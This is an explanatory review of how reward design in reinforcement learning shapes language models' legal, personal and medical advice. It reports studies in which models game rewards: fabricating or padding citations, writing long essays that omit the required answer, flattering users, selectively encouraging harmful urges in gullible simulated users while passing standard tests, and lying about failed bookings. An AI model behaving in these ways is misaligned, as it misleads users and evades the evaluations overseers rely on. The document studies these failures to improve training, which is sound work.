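In law, a model can sound expert as well as sure. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord kept my whole deposit to pay for repainting. Can I get it back?" and the model answers, "Under the covenant of quiet enjoyment and *Harlan v. Pruitt* (1994), such retention may, inter alia, be actionable." A short program could count the doctrine, the case and the Latin phrase in that answer. But the case is invented, and the doctrine protects a tenant's undisturbed use of the home, not a deposit. A useful answer would ask which state the tenant lives in, how worn the paint was and whether the landlord sent a list of deductions. Most tenants couldn't tell that the first answer is worthless, and a grader that doesn't look up the case could miss it too.

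In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often base models and post-trained models (those tuned to act as assistants) cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim. The 900 questions covered US federal cases, medicine and other sciences. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with a bad citation from 34% to 74%. Among base models, which seldom cite anything, the share fell from 9% to 1%. The gap between the two groups widened by 48 percentage points overall and by 42.5 points on the legal questions.

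A reward that counted citations would favour this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed, and it preferred post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. This doesn't prove that rewards cause fabrication. The post-trained models may have just been following the request for citations. Naboulsi had also predicted that if reward hacking were the cause, fabrication would rise most on obscure sources, and it didn't. Settling whether rewards cause fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

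### Training a model to sound like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on a deliberately flawed reward that counted citations, legal terms and total words but ignored whether the answer was right. They used no rubric or judge, so the experiment can show what happens when the reward measures only surface features, but not how often legal rubrics go wrong.

The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the training data were 476 questions from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. Some ask whether evidence is hearsay, others whether a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". For each question it wrote eight answers of at most 256 tokens, and GRPO compared them using

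reward = 1.0 × C + 0.7 × L + 0.3 × W

Here, C, L and W are the answer's counts of citations, legal terms and words, measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and limited to the range −3 to 3. An answer one standard deviation above average on all three earns 2.0, whether or not it is correct.

Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 new questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
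|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of formatted answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. If the trained model had kept answering 90% of the time and been right on 65.7% of those answers, its accuracy would have risen to 59%. But the 65.7% is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because it comes from about 35 answers and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model gave only five formatted answers and got one right.

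In one example, the correct answer to a question about a contract clause was yes. The untrained model replied only "Answer: Yes". The trained model never answered the question and instead wrote 203 words about severability, the principle that a contract can survive when one of its clauses is unlawful. That reply contained no citations or legal terms, so its extra reward came only from its length.

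### Does the reward favour never answering?

Sahoo and Shenk argue that never committing to an answer is the optimal response to such a reward. They assume that a model can write equally long and citation-filled text whether or not it ends with an answer. Since the reward ignores the answer, leaving it out doesn't lower the score. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores lower than an essay because it is so short. A model that always writes essays without answers therefore scores at least as high as one that writes similar essays with answers, and higher than one that is sometimes brief.

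The word "optimal" overstates what this proves. Under the same assumption, an essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" earns as much as the same essay without it, so the reward favours length whether or not the response commits to an answer. Leaving out the answer earns more only if responses that commit to one are shorter, and they don't have to be. The untrained model averaged 107 words while giving an answer 90% of the time.

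The assumption fails under the 256-token limit, because the reward keeps rising up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Sahoo and Shenk point out that an answer line then takes up tokens that could earn length reward. The pressure to omit the line must be slight, though, because "Answer: Yes" itself counts as two words.

The limit also suggests a simpler explanation. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 over the second half of training, and the average ended at exactly 256. The answer had to come last, so it was missing from any response that ran out of space first. The policy may have learned only to write too much, and if so, the paper's subtitle is wrong to call this "strategic abstention". Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. Letting the trained model write longer responses would separate them, but they leave that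 test to future work.

Sahoo and Shenk propose several repairs but report no training runs that use them. Developers could ask for the answer first, stop rewarding length before the response reaches the limit, penalize missing answers, or count only citations that appear in a case database. They could also add a correctness reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. That reward gives little incentive to answer, since a model that is right 55.6% of the time gains only 0.11 on average by doing so (0.556 − 0.444). Sahoo and Shenk estimate that the correctness term needs a weight above 2 for a bare correct answer to compete with an essay, and even at 2 the average gain from answering would be 0.22. Penalizing missing answers would create a stronger incentive, but it would also punish a model for declining a question that nobody could answer from the facts given.

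### Warning signs

The same paper tests several measures meant to reveal this kind of reward hacking. The Confidence Theater Score combines citations, legal terms and length into a number between 0 and 1. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost entirely because the answers got longer. Once nearly every answer scored close to 1, the score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a warning sign must not depend on the features that raise the reward.

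The Citation Plausibility Rate checks only the form of a citation, such as whether the year falls between 1789 and 2025. A bare case name passes if each party's name has at least three characters. The researchers' program found 12 case names in the trained model's answers to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program cut some names short, so a person would have to check each name against a database before calling it invented.

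Another measure, the Regret Gap, compares the rise in reward with the rise in correctness:

regret gap = gain in reward − α × gain in correctness

The exchange rate α is set from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that reward and correctness move together then. But here, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. A plain correlation between reward and correctness was more informative, since it stayed near zero through most of training. Both measures need an answer key, so neither would work for the tenant's question.

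### Padding answers with real statutes

Paying only for real citations removes the reward for inventing them, but a model can exploit that too. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Chinese court documents and then trained it to match the courts' results. In one experiment they added a bonus for authentic statutes:

bonus = real statute citations / all statute citations

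A citation counts as real if its name, number and quoted text match an official statute. The formula counts every mention, so repeating real citations raises the score. An answer that cites two real statutes and one invented one scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it keeps the invented statute but cites each real one five more times, it scores 12/13, or 0.92.

Hu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus, which stayed on throughout training, with a scheduled one. The scheduling method, LABPO, tests the model on a separate set of cases every 100 steps. When the best score has barely improved over four intervals, LABPO switches the bonus off and returns to the best checkpoint.

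| Training | Score for applying the right statutes | Authenticity bonus | Statute citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| With fixed bonus | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| With scheduled bonus | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the fixed bonus, the model cited statutes about four times as often but was hardly better at applying the right ones. Padding explains only part of the rise in the bonus, because the model also invented fewer citations. A rough calculation from the averages puts these at 1.5 per answer before reinforcement learning and 0.8 after. If the number had stayed at 1.5, the extra citations alone would have raised the bonus to about 0.88.

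Scheduling prevented most of the padding, and the statute score was slightly higher. In a larger experiment with six bonuses, the average score on a benchmark of Chinese judgments was 0.768 with no bonuses, 0.767 with all six on throughout and 0.779 with scheduling. The gains are small, and the method needs a set of cases with known results to detect when a bonus has stopped helping. Counting each statute only once would be a simpler way to stop repetition, but the model could still add real statutes unrelated to the case.

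### Rewards designed for legal answers

A legal rubric can at least penalize a missing answer. In the legal-practice rubrics that Lv and colleagues used, the conclusion is normally a core criterion, along with the facts, the reasoning and the statutory basis. A model that never reached a conclusion would lose the points for that criterion but could still earn the others. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a legal search agent, adds separate rewards for predicting the right statute, charge and prison term.

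*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of a legal answer into style, content and reasoning. The style reward measures how closely the wording resembles 1,000 real Chinese judgments. It therefore rewards an answer for looking like a legal document and penalises sentences much longer than those in real judgments. For content, a judge scores the answer on the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision.

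The content judge receives the question but no reference answer. Its instructions give the highest statute score to an answer that states the law's name, the article number and the content of the rule. The judge must also penalize unsupported content, but it has no statute book to check against. An answer that cites an invented article by number could therefore score higher than an honest answer such as "the housing law probably covers this".

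Even so, training on content rewards helped on questions with known answers. Cai and colleagues used the judge's scores to train a reward model, then used that model to train a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Its average over five legal tests rose from 60.6 to 66.7, while a reward based only on the final answer raised it only to 60.9. But the model trained on the final-answer reward was better at predicting statutes, scoring 80.5 against 78.6. Training on the reasoning reward added only 0.4 points on a separate test.

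*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges recognize the better of two legal answers, using 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. One question asks what an agency should do if a company doesn't pay a fine. The better answer gives the legal surcharge of 3% a day, capped at the amount of the fine. The worse one sounds just as professional but refers only to "a specified proportion".

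The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer in 86.9% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. It did best on legal knowledge (91.8%) and worst on understanding documents (81.4%) and drafting them (82.7%). Giving it a reference answer raised its overall accuracy to 91.8%. Having it write its own rubric first lowered its accuracy slightly, to 86.0%, and the same step lowered another judge, Kimi K2.5, from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues think that such rubrics focus on general virtues like clarity and miss the legal issue. Training Qwen3-8B as a judge on 39,000 legal pairs raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 79.0%, while giving it reference answers without training raised it to 82.3%.

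These figures may overstate accuracy on the comparisons that matter in training, because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score where a human reviewer agreed with the automatic ranking. GRPO often compares answers that are much closer.

A different benchmark with the same name tests whether reward models know when a model should decline to answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, took 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and supplied documents that either contained the answer or didn't. The reward model should prefer an answer in the first case and a refusal in the second. Ministral-8B, used as a reward model, chose correctly in 59.3% of pairs. Training on legal pairs raised that only to 61.9%, partly because refusals are short and the model could choose by length. When the researchers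 rewrote the training answers to have similar lengths, accuracy reached 81.8%. They didn't test whether a policy trained on this reward would give better advice.

### What lawyers have checked

People with legal training have checked these benchmarks more than they have checked the trained models. Five law master's students reviewed Huang and colleagues' pairs, and practising lawyers helped write PRBench's rubrics. Franzone and colleagues labelled their pairs using only language models, and they call for legal experts to check them. Legal experts helped Cai and colleagues define good answers, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Sahoo and Shenk report having lawyers grade a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

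In a study by Hu and colleagues, three annotators with legal training compared 500 pairs of reasoning traces without knowing which model wrote them. Half the pairs set the trained model against the original Qwen3-8B, and half against the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The paper reports that at least two annotators agreed on 96% of the pairs and that Gemini 3 Pro, the automatic judge, matched their combined verdict on 84%. It doesn't report how often the annotators preferred the trained model. The published comparison with DeepSeek-R1 comes from Gemini, which judged the trained model's reasoning more helpful in 70% of cases. The only trained model the annotators assessed was the one trained with scheduled bonuses, so it isn't known whether they would have marked down the one that cited statutes a dozen times per answer.

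## Personal advice and the reward for pleasing the user

Unlike a statute, the answer to whether a woman should forgive her sister can't be looked up. People often ask chatbots such questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with its model Claude, people sought advice on what to do next, mostly about health, work, relationships or money.

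In a personal dispute, the policy and the judge have only the user's account. A man who writes that his wife is controlling may be right, or he may have left out facts that make her look reasonable. Even with all the facts, sensible people can disagree about whether a job abroad matters more than an ageing parent. The man's approval of an answer is poor evidence that the advice will help him, because people in a quarrel usually like to hear that they are right.

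Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts don't warrant it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt, because agreeing with people who are right is good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can flatter people while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the statement but still approves of the person.

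### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

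OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither account reports a training run with only one of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

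An extra reward can change which answer scores highest, as the planted bonuses did in the CHERRL experiments. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering answer strongly enough, it gets a higher total reward than the candid one, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid answer.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour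 as a reason to block a release, even when the user tests look good.

A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating an answer that may flatter them, and can approve of it for any reason. A rubric judge isn't involved in the user's quarrel and scores answers against written criteria, so training on its scores rewards flattery only if the criteria, or the judge's interpretation of them, give credit for it. If "validates the user" is one of the weighted criteria, a flattering answer can outscore a candid one, just as it can with thumbs-up ratings. The user test failed because thumbs-up ratings couldn't reveal a fault that they reward, and a training judge's scores likewise can't reveal the judge's own mistakes.

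### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported a more extreme effect of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat with simulated users and repeatedly trained it on the conversations those users rated especially high or low. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for supporting the urge. The model's answers were almost entirely safe at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the users' harmful urges.

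The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

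Two fixes did less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in a separate booking task, where the model had been lying about failed bookings, it learned with the filter to talk users out of booking instead. All the users were simulated, and the researchers prompted some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such users but doesn't measure how many real users are like them.

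A model can target users who reward flattery only if it has clues about who they are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens without those clues. It built on *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used a training method from Tencent to make chatbots more empathetic. In this method, a language model plays a person with a problem and reports an emotion score after each reply, and the final score becomes the chatbot's reward. RLVER raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on an empathy benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, but by default one language model played the users in both training and the test.

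In RLVER's pool, 24.6% of the simulated people privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained models with that share set at different levels from 0% to 50%, then gave them 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had found the writer at fault in half the posts.

The untrained model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. That figure barely changed after training without validation-seekers, but when training included them, it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to their share. Explicitly asking for honesty made little difference. Across the runs with a validation-seeker share of 24.6% or 50%, the figure rose by 11 points for at-fault writers who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 for those who made no request.

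A model could endorse more at-fault writers because it has become worse at recognizing fault, or because it approves of everyone more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these with two measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here, H is the share of not-at-fault writers the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault writers it endorses, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A high d′ means the model treats the two groups differently, and a low c means it endorses easily. The untrained model's shares were 61% and 34%, which give a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of 0.07. If training raised them to 76% and 50%, d′ would still be about 0.7, but c would fall to −0.35. In the real results, the trained models also distinguished the two groups at least as well as before but endorsed both more readily.

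In one variation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a judge's rating of the whole conversation. The judge never saw what the user privately wanted, and its rubric didn't mention agreement. When they raised the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50%, endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The rise probably occurred because the judge could read the users' pleased replies. Even a rubric like this can therefore reward flattery if the judge takes a happy user as a sign of a good answer.

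### Why people prefer the flattering answer

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic advice affects people. They first measured how common such advice is, using 11 models and 11,587 prompts. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts where Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one example, which The Decoder reprinted, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

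The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a quarrel in which they were in the wrong and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model set up to either approve or disapprove of their actions.

| Effect of the approving reply | Imagined quarrels | Real conflict |
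|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the approving one. Making the reply's tone warmer or more neutral did not significantly change participants' judgments, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. Changing the tone alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

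Across the experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured these replies, even though they made participants less willing to apologize.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions right after they read or chatted, not how their relationships or well-being turned out.

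People reward agreement more in some settings than in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. They measured the preference for agreement by a margin, which is the chance that the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus the chance that it agreed less.

| Collection | Who chose | Margin overall | Margin on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
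|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But it is strong in Chatbot Arena when the user makes a mistaken claim about morals or other people. The person choosing there is usually the one who asked. The collections also differ in their prompts and instructions, so who chooses may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that an outside grader could rate personal advice better than the user, provided the criteria don't reproduce the user's preference.

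### Rubrics that ask for empathy

Criteria for good personal advice often reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For supportiveness, Claude instructed the judge to reward answers that "validate their views" and penalize those that challenge the user's position. For social harmony, it described the best answers as avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

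The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on 20 such values. For each value, one run used the original instructions and another used instructions that prioritized the opposite, such as honest criticism instead of support. The models answered 3,328 test messages containing claims, most of which needed to be challenged or qualified.

After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 pairs and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so rewarding these values added only about 2 points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause problems. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that rewarding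 kind-sounding values can make models more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that the effect is usually large.

Some rubrics for emotional support leave little room for judging anything else. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes a new rubric for each turn of a conversation. Every rubric must have exactly three parts: understanding the person's situation, responding to their feelings and offering help. The third part could include a criterion about whether a plan is wise, but no part is reserved for that.

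### Standards from clinicians and from Anthropic

Bad advice can do the most harm when the user is in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad answers for each area, and outside mental health experts reviewed the guides. They work much like a rubric, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned them into a training reward.

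They also distinguish sympathy from agreement. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do that, offers ways to calm down, and suggests people to contact. A criterion that rewarded only validation could score an answer that confirmed the belief just as highly.

Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the area. In OpenAI's automated tests of hard cases, the share of answers that followed the mental health guide rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the updated one. The two results compare the updated GPT-5 with different models, so they can't show whether the automated score exaggerates the improvement.

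The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. Some of that agreement is luck, since two clinicians who each marked a random half of the answers undesirable would agree 50% of the time. Against that baseline, 74%, the middle of the range, would be only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A judge trained to match one clinician would therefore often contradict another.

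Anthropic's 2026 study covers more ordinary problems. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, the model agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% otherwise, and users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships.

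Anthropic built practice scenarios from these patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, its written statement of how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics. The test was demanding because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an older model had already been sycophantic. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models and doesn't attribute the improvement to this training. Claude models also did the large-scale grading, with staff checking only a small sample, so a blind spot shared by the models could affect both the training and the measured result.

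### A rubric for someone about to resign

Suppose someone writes: "My manager tore my report apart in front of the whole team. I'm resigning tomorrow and emailing everyone the real reason. I have a month's savings and no other job. Help me write the email." A developer scores the reply on empathy, validation and next steps.

The flattering answer calls the meeting humiliating, says the user is right to leave, drafts the email and gives a timetable for sending it. The candid answer also calls the meeting humiliating and the anger understandable, but advises against resigning or emailing anyone yet. It warns that the user's savings may run out before they find another job, and suggests asking the manager privately what was wrong with the report while looking for other work. A third answer repeats the flattering one and adds, "Money may be tight and your manager may see it differently, but trust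 your gut."

| Criterion | Points | Flattering | Flattering with caveats | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the humiliation | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validates the user's perspective | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives concrete next steps | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Added:* Warns that the savings may run out | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Added:* Allows for the manager's side | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
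| *Added:* Endorses resigning tomorrow or sending the email | −10 | Yes | Yes | No |

On the first three criteria, the flattering answer scores 20 of 20 and the candid one 13, because the judge takes "perspective" to include the plan. With the added criteria, the flattering answer scores 10 of 30 (0.33) and the candid one 23 (0.77). With the caveats, the flattering answer scores 20 (0.67), or full marks if the judge mistakes them for a refusal to endorse the plan. Rewording the second criterion helps more. If it requires the answer to treat the anger as understandable without approving the plan, the candid answer scores 1.00 and the flattering answer with caveats falls to 0.43.

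The added criteria could do harm in other cases. Suppose another user is resigning tomorrow because her manager has groped her twice and the company ignored her complaint. Under the same criteria, a response would lose points for supporting her sound decision and gain points for suggesting that the manager may see it differently. A rubric written for her case could avoid this, but criteria reused across many prompts might not. Even in the first case, the user may understand the risk and prefer it to another month in that office. A criterion that credits explaining the risk, rather than penalizing any support for resigning, would leave that choice to the user.

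Penalties for agreement have also proved unreliable in training. When Zhang and colleagues penalized the policy for endorsing simulated users who wanted reflection or debate, endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. They also tried penalizing endorsement only when the user was at fault. One version of this penalty removed the unwanted endorsement completely in one run, partly in a second and not at all in a third. It preserved more deserved support than a penalty on all endorsement. But using it requires knowing who was at fault, and a judge who has heard only one side often can't tell.

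## Whether medical rubrics measure good care

Most of the medical experiments used HealthBench or similar rubrics to decide whether training had improved a model's advice. A higher score means better care only if the judge applies each criterion as a physician would and the criteria cover what matters for the patient. Researchers can check both conditions without training a model.

### Agreement between judges and physicians

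The simplest way to compare a judge with a physician is to count how often their verdicts match. But if a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met, a judge that marks all 100 as met will match 80% of the time without reading the answers. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, as Mahmoud and colleagues did to check their panel:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

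For "met", TP is the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician mark as met, FP the number that only the judge marks as met, and FN the number that only the physician marks as met. The careless judge gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44. A judge that recognizes 70 of the 80 met criteria and 15 of the 20 unmet ones has a macro-F1 of 0.79, although it matches the physician only slightly more often than the careless judge does, 85% of the time. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.45 in this example, so a score of 0.7 is less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

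When GPT-4.1 grades responses on HealthBench's consensus criteria, its verdicts have a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects this disagreement among physicians, because no judge can agree with both of two physicians who gave opposite verdicts. The figures support using GPT-4.1 in place of a physician as a grader, but a model trained on its verdicts would still learn a standard that physicians often dispute.

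Some studies report closer agreement. In *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a panel of three judges matched the consensus of five senior clinicians on 90% of verdicts about lung cancer questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, though agreement varied with the task. Matching a consensus is also easier than matching one physician, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual differences in judgment.

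Agreement is weaker on safety, one of the qualities that matter most. In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and a judge chose the better of two answers. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was between 0.57 and 0.61 on qualities such as completeness, but only 0.31 on safety. The clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was just as low.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared judges with two independent clinicians on 50 answers. The clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 with each other. GPT-5.5, as a judge, had a kappa of 0.26 with the stricter clinician and passed 17 answers that this clinician rejected. Requiring four judges to agree roughly halved that number. The sample is small, but a policy trained with such a lenient judge could learn to answer without asking for the facts it needs. This is an inference from the judges'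 grading, not a training result.

Judges can also be too strict. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on positive criteria (0.77 on another chance-corrected scale) than on negative ones (0.92), apparently because physicians gave credit more readily. GPT-4o-mini was instead too lenient in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, so developers have to measure a judge's bias on their own criteria.

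### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, a companion test with 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with chatbots. The clinicians wanted help with patient care, paperwork or finding evidence. Physicians wrote the rubrics. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), the rubrics average 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench.

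Physicians score lower than chatbots on this test. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, cite OpenAI's figures of 43.7% for answers written by physicians, 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The models may have given better advice, or the rubrics may favour models' thorough style. The physicians' effort could also affect their scores. In *MedRealMM*, physicians' considered answers scored higher than both the strongest model's answers and the replies physicians had originally given online.

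### Rigid and bundled criteria

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for flaws in all 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria for bundling several demands that a judge could grade separately. It flagged 65.4% as "misaligned or rigid", meaning that a criterion grades the wrong thing, makes a false assumption or demands something the prompt didn't ask for.

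These rates depend heavily on which model does the checking, and no clinician reviewed the flaws the models flagged. When the researchers counted only flaws that a majority of five models flagged, the rates fell to 11.3% for bundling and 55.9% for rigidity. The share of rubrics flagged as easy to game ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% depending on the model, so the audit doesn't show how common that flaw is. The same models agreed closely when they graded answers (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) but agreed little on which criteria were flawed (0.08 to 0.30).

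The rate for rigid criteria may be too high, because good medical advice often covers things the patient didn't ask about. The family of the man on warfarin asked only about ibuprofen, so a criterion that requires sending him to hospital could count as rigid, even though it is the most important one. Where a criterion really is rigid, a policy could learn to include the required item whether or not it suits the patient. Similarly, Chen and colleagues complain that HealthBench's weights were set by hand, with no explanation of why one item matters more than another.

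Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether bundling changes scores. An invented criterion for an answer about back pain is worth 9 points and asks for either "at least one of" or "all of" three warning signs: numbness around the groin, trouble passing urine and weakness in both legs. The last column shows the points if three separate criteria replace it.

| Signs mentioned | "At least one of" | "All of" | Three criteria worth 3 points each |
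|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Two | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Three | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Splitting a 9-point criterion that lists three signs into three 3-point criteria changes the score of an answer that mentions only one sign. The score falls from 9 to 3 if the original wording was "at least one of", but rises from 0 to 3 if it was "all of". If the criterion deducts points instead, the score rises in the first case and falls in the second.

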